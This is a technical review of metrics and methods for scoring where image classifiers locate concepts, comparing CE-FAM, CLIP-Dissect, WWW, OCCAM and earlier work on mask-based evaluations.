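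For colours, CLIP-Dissect and CE-FAM have nearly the same raw AUC, at 0.101 and 0.100, but their NRA differs by 0.099. WWW has a clearly lower AUC than CE-FAM on colours but a marginally higher NRA. Kuroki and Yamasaki remark that the methods differ less without normalisation, and they defend normalisation as reasonable if the aim is to place a result between an upper and a lower bound. But the bounds alone cannot explain the colour scores. The average bounds are 0.146 apart, so a difference of 0.001 in AUC should produce a difference of about 0.007 in NRA.

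One cause is the order of averaging. Kuroki and Yamasaki appear to normalise each image before averaging, which makes a given gain in AUC count for much more on a small mask. A gain of 0.02 raises NRA by 0.48 when the mask covers 1% of the image, but by only 0.07 when it covers 30%. If method X beats method Y by 0.02 in AUC on an image with the small mask and loses by 0.02 on one with the large mask, their average AUCs are equal but X's average NRA is 0.21 higher.

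CE-FAM's results show this effect in isolation because the method produces a map for every concept. The reported NRA for colours (0.294) is lower than the value calculated from the averages (0.34), as it is for objects, parts and materials. This suggests that CE-FAM's maps do better on masks of moderate size than on very small ones, because the average of ratios gives very small masks more weight.

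For CLIP-Dissect on colours, however, the reported NRA of 0.393 is higher than the 0.34 given by the formula. This may be because its colour maps are relatively good on small patches. But its averages also omit concepts that it matched to no channel, whereas the average bounds cover all the images, so the figures may describe different sets of masks. The published averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but scoring both methods on the same concept-image pairs would be.

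### Negative values, rescaling and coarse grids

Negative values can push EPG above 1. Suppose a map's values sum to 30 inside the mask, while outside it the positive values sum to 30 and the negative ones to −40. The whole map sums to 20, so the EPG is 30/20, or 1.5. Some saliency methods produce negative values to mark pixels that count against a class. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses EPG under the name "energy game" and adds a score for the sign, "positive percentage", which divides the sum of the positive values in the object's box by the sum of all absolute values there.

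Another way to remove negative values is to rescale the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. Russo and colleagues do this before computing EPG. Rescaling doesn't change how the pixels rank, so it has no effect on NRA, but it can change EPG a lot. For example, a map with the value 3 on a mask covering 10% of the image and 2 everywhere else has an EPG of 0.14, slightly above the chance level of 0.10. Rescaling turns the 3s into 1s and the 2s into 0s, which raises the EPG to 1.0.

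The reverse can also happen. If a map is 1 on the same mask and 0 elsewhere, except for a single pixel at −1, setting the negative value to zero gives an EPG of 1.0. Rescaling instead uses that one pixel as the minimum, which raises the rest of the background to half the maximum and lowers the EPG to 0.18.

Russo and colleagues also assign a score of 0 to a constant map, which would score $m$ under the plain formula. They compare their results with scores taken from *CE-FAM*, whose formula has no rescaling step. The two formulas give the same score for any map whose lowest value is already 0, as is usual after ReLU, so the comparison is probably sound, though it would not be for maps with a high background.

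A coarse grid limits the EPG a heatmap can reach. When the 7-by-7 grid from ResNet50's last block is enlarged, one active cell becomes a peak that fades to zero over 32 pixels in each direction. If the cat's head, 40 pixels by 40, is centred on a cell, the best possible map activates that cell alone and has an EPG of 0.74. If the head is centred on the point where four cells meet, no map from this grid can score above 0.38. Moving the cat 16 pixels horizontally and 16 vertically can therefore roughly halve the highest possible score, even if the classifier detects the head equally well in both positions. A smaller part, 16 pixels by 16, scores at most 0.19 when centred on a cell.

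NRA falls much less here, provided ties are handled sensibly. In the unfavourable position, a map with all four cells equally active still ranks nearly all of the head's pixels above the rest and scores close to 1. When a deep layer scores badly on parts in EPG but tolerably in NRA, the blob is probably centred correctly but too wide.

Raatikainen and Rahtu found signs of the same limit when they compared classifiers. With ViT-B/32, a transformer, the best saliency method scored 30.6% on all objects, almost the same as the best method with ResNet50. On small objects, the transformer scored 13.8% and ResNet50 scored 11.9%. They point out that ResNet50's maps are much more spread out.

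### Sanity checks for the metrics

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines how well 18 metrics distinguish a correct description of a channel from one that is too narrow or too broad. In one example, a channel that responds to pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active only for the dogs and the cat. A metric computed only on the active pictures gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because every active picture shows an animal. A metric that measures only whether the channel is active when the concept is present gives "dog" a perfect score. Of the three descriptions, only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

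They turned this into two tests. The missing labels test removes half of a concept's labels at random, and the extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones. A good metric's score should drop in both cases. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of channels in each test. This had to hold both for real channels, taken from eight settings with vision and language models, and for idealised channels that match a concept perfectly.

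Five metrics passed, including IoU, which dropped for 93.6% of real channels when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra labels. Recall, defined here as the share of active inputs that contain the concept, dropped for 98.7% and 0% of channels respectively. Precision, defined here as the share of the concept's inputs that activate the channel, dropped for 45.7% and 99.8%. Most failures occurred with rare concepts. When a concept was present in more than a tenth of the inputs, every metric except recall detected the extra labels.

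Oikarinen and colleagues tested neither EPG nor NRA, but their result for recall applies almost directly to EPG. If the inputs are pixels and the activations are weighted by strength, their recall is EPG. Adding pixels to a mask can't reduce the total heatmap value inside it, so EPG can't drop in the extra labels test. A map that shows only a cat's leg therefore scores at least as well against Broden's "cat" mask as against its "leg" mask.

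NRA does not have this limitation. The table shows the results of both tests on a perfect map for a mask of 10%, with ties ordered randomly.

| Change to the mask | EPG | NRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Half of its pixels removed at random | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| As many pixels again added at random | 1.0 | 0.45 |

For a mask of 1%, the two NRA values are 0.88 and 0.47, so the score remains sensitive when the concept is small. One of the metrics that failed is called AUC, but it measures the area under a curve used to judge yes-or-no classifiers, so its failure has no bearing on the area under the IoU curve.

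The checks carry over less well in another respect, because the Broden tests leave out images without the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues scored channels over a whole dataset, including inputs without the concept, and their results depended on which inputs they used. In the extra labels test, Pearson correlation dropped for 99.9% of channels when they sampled inputs evenly, but for only 60.3% when half the sample consisted of the most strongly activating inputs. The Broden tests select inputs differently, but they too remove inputs on which an overly broad map would go wrong. A method that highlights any animal when asked for "cat" loses points only in photographs that show a cat and another animal together.

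Passing is also only a minimum requirement, as they acknowledge. In another experiment, they used channels whose correct label was known, such as those in a classifier's output layer, and measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that IoU scored lower than correlation because it reduces activations to on or off, and because one threshold rarely suits all channels. NRA's many thresholds might close some of that gap, though nobody seems to have tested NRA in this experiment.

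An older paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), checked the consistency of faithfulness metrics that need no mask. These metrics measure how the classifier's score changes as pixels are altered in the order of importance given by a saliency map. The test used one network, 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, four saliency methods and an edge detector as a baseline.

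They tested whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it is random, and values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Different metrics also ranked the methods differently. Altering the most important pixels first put the saliency methods in roughly the opposite order from altering the least important first. Some rankings also changed depending on whether pixels were replaced with an average colour or with random colours.

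These numbers don't apply to EPG or NRA, which compare a map with a fixed mask and don't alter the image. Tomsett and colleagues also caution that their results come from a single model and only illustrate what can go wrong. But their question about individual images does apply, because average scores can put one method ahead of another even if the order is reversed in a large minority of photographs. Kuroki and Yamasaki report averages without any measure of spread. Computing alpha from the scores they already have for each image would show how much a user can rely on the ranking for a new photograph.

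## Results of the comparisons that use all three scores

Kuroki and Yamasaki used the three scores to compare CE-FAM with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, two earlier methods that name a classifier's channels. All three methods take their knowledge of concepts from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. None of them needs masks to draw a map, so the masks can be reserved for testing.

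### How each method makes a map

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, set out to name channels without an annotated dataset such as Broden. Their method has three steps:

1. Take any large set of images and any list of words, and use CLIP to compute how similar each image is to each word.
2. Run the same images through the classifier and record each channel's average activation over its grid.
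3. Give each channel the word whose similarities best match the channel's activations across the images.

They tried four ways of measuring the match in the third step. The best, called SoftWPMI, scores a word $t$ for a channel $k$ as

$$\mathrm{sim}(t,k)=\sum_x \log\Big(1+p(x\in B_k)\,\big(p(t\mid x)-1\big)\Big)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

$B_k$ is the set of images that show whatever the channel detects. Nobody knows this set, so each image $x$ gets a probability of belonging to it. The probability is 0.998 for the image that activates the channel most, falls to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word $t$ for image $x$. If $p(t\mid x)$ is close to 0, the word loses about 6.2 points when the image ranks first and 3.5 when it ranks hundredth, so one unsuitable image does not rule a word out. The last term lowers the score of words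 that would fit most channels, and $\lambda$ controls by how much.

The second step discards all information about position. A channel that responds to dogs and one that responds to the grass around them look alike if their average activations rise and fall in the same photographs. Oikarinen and Weng, who wanted to name channels rather than produce maps, call this the main limitation of their method compared with earlier work. Kuroki and Yamasaki get a map for "head" by using the activation map of a channel that CLIP-Dissect has matched to "head".

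Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, also start from the images that activate a channel most. Their score for concept $j$ averages over $n$ such images:

$$s_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{o=1}^{n}\Big(\cos(v_o,t_j)-\cos(v_o,t_{tem})\Big)$$

Here $v_o$ is CLIP's representation of an image, $t_j$ its representation of a phrase containing the concept, and $t_{tem}$ its representation of the same phrase without the concept ("a photo of"). Every concept whose score exceeds a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the highest score becomes a name for the channel, so the channel can have several names.

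The subtracted term is the same for every concept, so it doesn't change which concept comes first for a channel, but it does change how many concepts pass the threshold. Suppose two concepts have similarities of 0.25 and 0.24, the empty phrase has 0.20, and $\alpha$ is 0.95. Without the subtraction, the second concept has 96% of the first one's score and passes. With it, the scores are 0.05 and 0.04, so the second concept has 80% of the first one's score and fails.

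WWW can also draw a heatmap that sums several channels, weighted by how much each contributes to the predicted class. This heatmap can mix several concepts because WWW selects the channels by their importance for the prediction. The comparison in *CE-FAM* uses single-channel activation maps for WWW too.

CE-FAM leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small network that branches off from it. With ResNet50, the branch receives the average activation of every channel in all four blocks, which gives 3,840 numbers. Three layers turn these into 512 numbers, the length of CLIP's representation of an image. Training on ImageNet's more than one million training images, for up to 150 passes, reduces the difference between the branch's output and CLIP's representation of the same image. A second loss term, with a weight of only 0.001, trains the branch's output to have the same similarity to each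 concept word as CLIP's representation has. After training, the similarity between the branch's output and the text "a photo of a head" is the concept score for "head".

CE-FAM draws the map with Grad-CAM's formula, using this concept score in place of the class score. It does this separately for each block, which gives four candidate maps for ResNet50. To rank them, it replaces up to 20 of a block's most important channels, one after another, with the block's average value and records how far the concept score falls. The area under the curve of these drops is the association score, and the map from the block with the highest score is the method's first choice.

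Applied to the class score, the same procedure measures a concept's contribution to the prediction. In one example from Kuroki and Yamasaki, ResNet50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. The concept "yellow" made a large negative contribution to the score for the correct class, and covering the yellow regions patch by patch corrected the prediction.

All three methods use CLIP to compare whole images with words, so they can mislabel a channel when two objects often appear together. If photographs of rails usually also show trains, a channel that responds to trains will be active in the same images that CLIP rates as similar to "rail". The channel could then be labelled "rail" even though its map lies on the trains. Only a test with masks, or a person looking at the map, would reveal the mistake.

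### The tests and their average results

Kuroki and Yamasaki tested three classifiers trained on ImageNet: ResNet50, the smaller ResNet18, and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used the same version of CLIP for every method and ran the two earlier methods' published code with default settings. For Broden, the concept list was the dataset's own labels. For ImageNet-S, which adds masks to images from ImageNet, the list was ImageNet's class names, such as "jay", and the maps came only from the classifier's last layer. An extra test on Broden used a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a dataset of place photographs.

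Each cell below gives EPG, NRA and hit rate, in that order. The Broden figures are averages over the four concept types.

| Test | Classifier | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broden, best of four maps | ResNet50 | 0.146 / 0.334 / 0.199 | 0.117 / 0.278 / 0.114 | 0.154 / 0.361 / 0.247 |
| | ResNet18 | 0.114 / 0.318 / 0.133 | 0.100 / 0.298 / 0.071 | 0.152 / 0.351 / 0.230 |
| | ResNet18 (Places365) | 0.118 / 0.298 / 0.114 | 0.136 / 0.379 / 0.091 | 0.152 / 0.338 / 0.221 |
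| Broden, first choice | ResNet50 | 0.106 / 0.220 / 0.105 | 0.070 / 0.180 / 0.048 | 0.124 / 0.239 / 0.149 |
| | ResNet18 | 0.092 / 0.231 / 0.071 | 0.079 / 0.216 / 0.038 | 0.115 / 0.236 / 0.159 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 0.047 / 0.105 / 0.013 | 0.076 / 0.232 / 0.017 | 0.138 / 0.273 / 0.193 |
| ImageNet-S, first choice | ResNet50 | 0.614 / 0.588 / 0.662 | 0.625 / 0.595 / 0.674 | 0.619 / 0.614 / 0.744 |
| | ResNet18 | 0.504 / 0.563 / 0.260 | 0.503 / 0.527 / 0.138 | 0.528 / 0.492 / 0.531 |
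| | ViT-B/16 | 0.241 / 0.171 / 0.045 | 0.437 / 0.448 / 0.038 | 0.666 / 0.671 / 0.783 |

CE-FAM has the highest hit rate in all nine rows, the highest EPG in eight and the highest NRA in seven. Its lead in NRA is sometimes too small to mean much without a measure of spread. For example, with ResNet18 and each method's first choice on Broden, it scores 0.236 against CLIP-Dissect's 0.231.

The gap is widest for the transformer, where Kuroki and Yamasaki found the single-channel maps noisy. They also saw no consistent theme in the images that most activate the transformer's channels, which WWW uses to name those channels. If single channels in a transformer rarely correspond to one concept, a method that combines many channels has an advantage.

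Naming channels more accurately doesn't seem to lead to better heatmaps. Ahn and colleagues tested how often a method gives a channel in ResNet50's final layer the exact name of the class it stands for. They call this the "hit rate", but it is different from the hit rate used to score heatmaps. Choosing from about 80,000 nouns, WWW named 64.5% of the channels correctly and CLIP-Dissect named 45.6%. On Broden, however, WWW's heatmaps for the same type of classifier score lower than CLIP-Dissect's on all three measures. The naming test covers only the final layer, though, while the Broden heatmaps come from the four blocks before it.

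All three methods score far higher on ImageNet-S than on Broden. In ImageNet-S, each concept is a class that the network learned to recognise, and many photographs show one large object, which raises the chance level for EPG. Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that information about objects is concentrated in the last layer, the only one they used in this test. They don't include an ordinary Grad-CAM map for each class, which would be a natural baseline and would show whether the branch trained on CLIP improves on a map that needs no training.

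### Best of four or first choice

Most methods have several candidate maps for a concept. CE-FAM has one for each block, and CLIP-Dissect can match several channels to the same word. Kuroki and Yamasaki noticed that the channel with the highest association score doesn't always produce the best map, and that the best channel varies by image. So in their main test, they computed the NRA of each method's four highest-ranked candidates and kept the highest value.

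The first test requires the mask, which a user with a new photograph doesn't have. The second test scores only the candidate that the method ranks first, so it comes closer to what a user would see. The table shows how the hit rates for ResNet50 change from the first test to the second.

| Concept type | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.215 → 0.147 | 0.154 → 0.110 | 0.436 → 0.299 |
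| Part | 0.113 → 0.050 | 0.052 → 0.025 | 0.185 → 0.110 |
| Colour | 0.270 → 0.154 | 0.185 → 0.025 | 0.114 → 0.044 |
| Material | 0.198 → 0.070 | 0.063 → 0.032 | 0.255 → 0.145 |
| Average | 0.199 → 0.105 | 0.114 → 0.048 | 0.247 → 0.149 |

CE-FAM's average hit rate falls from 0.247 to 0.149, so about one first-choice map in seven is a hit. The proportion is three in ten for objects and less than one in twenty for colours.

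The drop suggests that CE-FAM's association score often picks the wrong block. Kuroki and Yamasaki report that lower layers matter for colours, while the best maps for other types come from both the third and fourth blocks. Comparing the score's first choice with a random block would show how much the score contributes.

Taking the best of four also raises the chance level, because using the annotated region to choose the best map improves the scores even of random maps. In the earlier example with ten equal cells, a map that ranks the cells at random has an average NRA of 0.06 and is a hit 20% of the time. The best of four such maps, drawn independently, has an average NRA of 0.52 and is a hit 59% of the time. Real candidates resemble one another, so the effect must be smaller in practice. But in the best-of-four results, an NRA of 0 no longer corresponds to chance, and absolute values such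 as 0.361 overstate how good the maps are.

The results show little sign that selecting the best of four candidates favours CE-FAM, even though CE-FAM always has four. CLIP-Dissect gives each channel only one name, and the four blocks of ResNet18 have 960 channels in total, so at most 240 of Broden's concepts can have four candidates. With ResNet50, the selection raises average NRA by 0.122 for CE-FAM, 0.114 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.098 for WWW. For both ResNets trained on ImageNet, the three methods also rank in the same order on every average score in both tests.

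### Concepts without a map

CLIP-Dissect and WWW start from channels and look for names, so some concepts end up without a map and affect only the hit rate.

For materials with the ResNet18 trained on Places365, WWW has the highest NRA of the three methods, 0.496, and the lowest hit rate, 0.011. CE-FAM has an NRA of 0.358 and a hit rate of 0.248. If about half of WWW's maps were hits, which is plausible for an average NRA close to 0.5, WWW had a map for only about 2% of the pairs, which could be a single material out of 32. The high NRA may come from one or two channels that happen to work well, and a user can learn almost nothing from it about how WWW handles materials in general.

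The same figure distorts the overall result for this classifier. WWW has the highest average NRA, 0.379 against CE-FAM's 0.338, but materials account for 0.035 of the 0.041 difference.

Kuroki and Yamasaki decided against giving missing maps a fixed value because the results would then depend on the distribution of the samples. For NRA, however, 0 would be a reasonable value because it is the chance level. If WWW really had a map for only 2% of the material pairs, scoring the missing maps as 0 would lower its average NRA for materials from 0.496 to about 0.01.

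A similar reversal occurs on ImageNet-S with ResNet18, where CE-FAM has the lowest NRA but by far the highest hit rate. The last block of ResNet18 has 512 channels, so if each receives one name, CLIP-Dissect can cover at most 512 of the 919 classes that have masks. If the classes are about equally common and missing maps counted as 0, its average NRA would be at most 0.31, well below CE-FAM's 0.492.

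ResNet50 has 2,048 channels in its last block, enough for every class. CLIP-Dissect's NRA is only slightly higher with ResNet50 than with ResNet18 (0.588 versus 0.563), but its hit rate is much higher (0.662 versus 0.260). Its low hit rate with ResNet18 is therefore probably due more to missing maps than to badly placed ones.

Kuroki and Yamasaki give CLIP-Dissect a score of 0.000 on all three measures for colours with the transformer. An EPG of zero would mean that the maps put practically none of their value on the right colour in any image. More likely, CLIP-Dissect matched no colour to any channel. Its averages include these zeros. Without them, its average NRA would be 0.140 instead of 0.105, still the lowest of the three methods. Apparently, a missing concept is left out of its type's average, while a type that is missing entirely counts as 0.

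### Colours and the weighting of concept types

CE-FAM does worst on colours. In the best-of-four test with ResNet50, its hit rate for colours is 0.114, against 0.270 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.185 for WWW. With ResNet18, the figures are 0.146, 0.254 and 0.206. Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few channels are enough to represent a colour, so a weighted sum of many channels may only add noise.

In the same test, however, CE-FAM has the highest EPG for colours with both classifiers, at 0.169 for ResNet50 and 0.181 for ResNet18. A relatively large share of its maps' value falls on the right colour, but the maps rank the pixels less well overall. This may be because they highlight some patches of the colour strongly and miss others, which EPG doesn't penalise.

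For objects, parts and materials, CE-FAM has the highest hit rate in every Broden test. It also has the highest EPG and NRA, with a few exceptions. With ResNet50, CLIP-Dissect's best-of-four maps for materials have a higher EPG than CE-FAM's (0.170 against 0.147). With ResNet18, CLIP-Dissect's first choices for parts have a slightly higher NRA (0.199 against 0.190).

Whether CE-FAM leads overall therefore depends partly on how much weight colours get. The published averages give each type a weight of one quarter, so eleven colour words count as much as 584 objects. The table shows the best-of-four hit rates for ResNet50 averaged with two other weightings, one based on the number of annotations of each type in Broden, of which colours make up 59%, and the other on the number of labels, of which colours make up about 1%.

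| Weighting of the four types | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as published | 0.199 | 0.114 | 0.247 |
| By number of annotations | 0.234 | 0.156 | 0.208 |
| By number of labels | 0.187 | 0.123 | 0.357 |

CLIP-Dissect has a higher hit rate than CE-FAM when the results are weighted by annotations, but CE-FAM's hit rate is almost twice CLIP-Dissect's when they are weighted by labels. The order changes when colours get more than about 43% of the weight, if the other three types share the rest equally.

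These figures are only illustrative, because Kuroki and Yamasaki may have averaged by label within each type. If so, the annotation weighting would not reproduce the hit rate over all pairs. The reversal also depends on the classifier. It persists for ResNet50 when only first choices count (0.136 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.119 for CE-FAM), but with ResNet18, CE-FAM stays ahead in the best-of-four test (0.209 against 0.185).

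The right weighting depends on the purpose. For looking up arbitrary words from the list, the average over labels matters most, and it favours CE-FAM. CLIP-Dissect is the better choice for someone who mainly needs to know where a classifier's colour channels respond, regardless of the overall average.

### Changing the branch but not the classifier

Kuroki and Yamasaki also varied CE-FAM's training while keeping the same ResNet50. The table gives the average best-of-four scores on Broden.

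| Training of the branch | EPG | NRA | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standard version | 0.154 | 0.361 | 0.247 |
| CLIP, last block only | 0.156 | 0.348 | 0.234 |
| CLIP, no concept words in training | 0.152 | 0.338 | 0.209 |
| SigLIP, standard version | 0.157 | 0.388 | 0.295 |
| SigLIP, last block only | 0.156 | 0.374 | 0.274 |
| SigLIP, no concept words in training | 0.151 | 0.383 | 0.283 |

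Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a newer vision-language model of the same kind, raises the hit rate by about a fifth, more than either of the other changes. EPG barely changes in any row, so a comparison based on that score alone would not have shown the improvement.

In the versions without concept words, the branch learns only to imitate the vision-language model's representation of images, and the labels are introduced after training. With CLIP, the scores drop but remain slightly above CLIP-Dissect's 0.334 and 0.199, so the method is useful for concepts that nobody thought of before training. Kuroki and Yamasaki point out that the branch still needs training images, so the test is zero-shot only for the labels. They also expect training images related to the concepts to give better results.

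The classifier's own computations are identical in all six rows, so a higher score comes from a branch that combines the classifier's channels into better maps, not from a classifier that represents concepts better. The scores measure how well concepts can be located using the classifier's channels, and they depend on the vision-language model as well as the classifier.

Kuroki and Yamasaki say that the vision-language model limits their method. CLIP's representation of an image tends to reflect the most prominent contents, which makes finer concepts hard to predict. This difficulty may help explain the low scores for parts. They also warn that a very large list of concepts adds noise from irrelevant ones.

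The branch has to be trained for each classifier, although its hit rate exceeded those of the two older methods within a few passes over the training images. CLIP-Dissect needs no training, and Oikarinen and Weng report that it named all the channels in five layers of ResNet50 in under four minutes on one GPU.

### A later comparison: OCCAM

Only one later paper appears to have used all three scores. In May 2026, Russo and colleagues applied them to OCCAM, a method for classifiers whose internal values are not accessible. OCCAM first asks Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, to list the things in a photograph. Its segmentation model, SAM 3, then outlines each of them. (A separate experiment removes these regions to see how the prediction changes.)

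To score the regions on ImageNet-S, Russo and colleagues select the name on Gemma's list that is most similar to the image's label. They then combine SAM 3's outline for that name with the Grad-CAM map. This step uses the classifier's internal values, but they do it only for the evaluation.

The scores for the earlier methods are previously published values, rounded to two decimals; the methods were not rerun. Each cell gives EPG, NRA and hit rate.

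| Classifier | CE-FAM | OCCAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.62 / 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.56 / 0.68 |
| ResNet18 | 0.53 / 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.65 / 0.56 / 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.67 / 0.67 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.66 |

Russo and colleagues conclude that OCCAM matches or surpasses the earlier methods, but this holds only for ResNet18. With ResNet50, OCCAM has the highest EPG of the four methods but the lowest NRA. With the transformer, CE-FAM is ahead on all three scores.

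OCCAM's results for the two ResNets are identical to two decimals, and those for the transformer differ by at most 0.02, while CE-FAM's hit rate varies between 0.53 and 0.78. OCCAM's results vary so little because its outlines come from SAM 3 and its concept names from Gemma 3. The classifier affects the scored map only through Grad-CAM, which changes the values inside the outline. The scores therefore mostly measure how well these two models find the labelled object, and they would hardly change if the classifier used very different evidence.

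An EPG of 0.65 is surprisingly low for a dedicated segmentation model, because almost all of the map's value would lie inside the mask if SAM 3 outlined the right object accurately. The selected name may often refer to something else, such as the object's surroundings or a part of the object that SAM 3 outlines on several animals. Tied zeros outside the outline could also lower the NRA.

The hit rates in the table are not strictly comparable either. Russo and colleagues leave an image out of OCCAM's hit rate if they could not align a proposed concept with the label, whereas a missing map counts as a miss for CLIP-Dissect and WWW. If one image in ten were left out, counting those images as misses would lower OCCAM's hit rate for ResNet50 from 0.68 to 0.61.

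The localisation test excludes Broden because its images have many labels and OCCAM proposes many concepts, which makes it hard to match concepts to labels. OCCAM therefore has no localisation scores for parts, colours or materials.

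## Studies that score concept maps on masks in other ways

Network Dissection scored channels against masks in 2017, and papers from 2018 and 2020 measured nearly the same thing as CE-FAM, which is how well the map for a given concept matches its mask. Kuroki and Yamasaki justify their evaluation partly by saying that earlier work had not measured how accurate concept regions are. That claim is too broad for the whole field, but it is fair for the two methods they compare with CE-FAM, because the papers on CLIP-Dissect and WWW mainly tested whether channels received the right names.

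### Two earlier evaluations

In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi compared two ways of finding a concept's region in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. One way uses the single channel that best fits the concept's masks. The other learns a weight $w_k$ for every channel $k$ in the layer and combines them:

$$M(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

The bracket is 1 wherever the channel's activation $A_k$ exceeds $T_k$, the same threshold as in Network Dissection, and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the region is wherever that value exceeds 0.5. Both versions used masks from training images, either to pick the channel or to fit the weights, and were scored on separate validation images.

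Fong and Vedaldi computed IoU, pooled over images, for each of 682 Broden concepts. Unlike Network Dissection, they pooled only images that contain the concept. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel.

| Layer of AlexNet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination equal or better | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |

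In the fifth layer, a single channel scored best for about 166 concepts. Fong and Vedaldi attributed most of these cases to overfitting on concepts with very few training images, or to masks that cover less than 1% of the image on average.

They also looked at images one by one. For "dog" and "train", the best single channel had an IoU of 0 on many images, often because no activation passed the threshold.

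*Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear classifier that recognises a concept from a network's internal values, and draws the concept's map in two ways. The gradient versions measure how strongly small changes to each pixel affect the internal values that matter most to the concept classifier. The occlusion version moves a black patch of 30 by 30 pixels across the image in steps of 10 pixels and records how the concept score changes.

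They tested on images they generated themselves, loosely modelled on skin lesions. Each has a large shape on a black background with small markers on it, such as stars, hexagons and ellipses, and combinations of markers determine the class. Because a program drew the images, the exact position of every marker is known. Averaged over the ten concepts, the occlusion maps recovered 68% of the mask, compared with 38% and 36% for the two gradient versions. The best average IoU was 26%.

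Maps improved from VGG16 to ResNet50 to SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex of the three networks, but concept classification accuracy fell from 85.7% to 81.1% to 72.8%. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that complex networks represent concepts better, which fits the maps but not their classification results. A network's concept maps can evidently improve without its recognition of concepts improving too.

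A later paper, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), compared its own method with Network Dissection, Net2Vec and a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 channels, using the same rule to turn each method's output into a region. Comparing concept regions was thus an established kind of test before CE-FAM. Kuroki and Yamasaki added a correction for mask size and a comparison among methods that are not given masks.

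### Cut-offs and curves

Lucieri and colleagues kept the top 2% of pixels in every map, which limits how high their IoU can be. If all the masks were the same size, a recall of 68% and an IoU of 26% would imply that each mask covers about 0.9% of the image. Even a perfect map would then have an IoU of only 0.44, because more than half of the pixels it has to keep lie outside the mask. NRA avoids this problem by using many cut-offs.

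The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also avoids a single cut-off. At each threshold, precision is the share of the kept pixels that lie in the mask, and recall is the share of the mask's pixels that are kept. The area is 1 for a map that ranks every mask pixel above all other pixels. A random map scores, on average, the share of the image that the mask covers, so the chance level varies with mask size.

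Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, used AUPRC to score maps from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, behaves like a channel with its own activation map. Their autoencoder has 32,768 latents and works on CLIP's internal values for each image patch, which gives maps of 16 by 16 cells.

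The test used 2,000 validation images and 150 categories from ADE20K, a dataset related to the ADE images in Broden. The latents scored 0.399 on average. Attention maps from two vision-language models that generate text scored 0.302 (LLaVA-NeXT) and 0.098 (BLIP-2). The comparison favours the latents because Choi and Lim matched them to categories by their AUPRC on annotated training images, but did not do this for the attention maps. The latents did worse on small objects, which Choi and Lim attribute to the coarse grid. They use the regions to cover or isolate a concept and see whether CLIP still recognises the class, and say that precise masks are not their main aim.

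Another common measure is pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels that a method correctly places inside or outside the mask. The table shows these measures for the earlier maps A and B, with a mask covering 10% of the image. Map A is a small spot inside the mask, and map B covers the mask and an equal area around it. Pixels with equal values are ranked in random order, and pixel accuracy counts every pixel with a positive value as placed inside the mask.

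| Map | EPG | NRA | AUPRC | IoU of the top 2% | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spot inside the mask | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| B: twice the mask's area | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Perfect map | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Blank map | undefined | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

AUPRC, like NRA, is higher for B than for A, though by a smaller margin. For a map with B's error, AUPRC stays at 0.50 whatever the size of the mask, whereas NRA falls as the mask grows. Scores at the fixed cut-off are nearly the same for A and B. Pixel accuracy is as high for a blank map as for B, because most of the image is background, all of which a blank map gets right.

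*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) studies concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first score a list of named concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. Its models take each score from CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's name. Most of that similarity can be split into contributions from each image patch and each attention head, the parts of a transformer that gather information from different patches. Adding up the heads' contributions at each patch gives a concept map. The paper's method, CHILI, smooths each head's map and gives more weight to heads whose maps overlapped the masks in training images.

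The table shows results on ImageNet for whole objects and for parts such as heads and paws. All values are percentages.

| Target and method | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Objects, all heads equal | 76.78 | 57.14 | 82.89 |
| Objects, CHILI | 78.79 | 60.22 | 84.86 |
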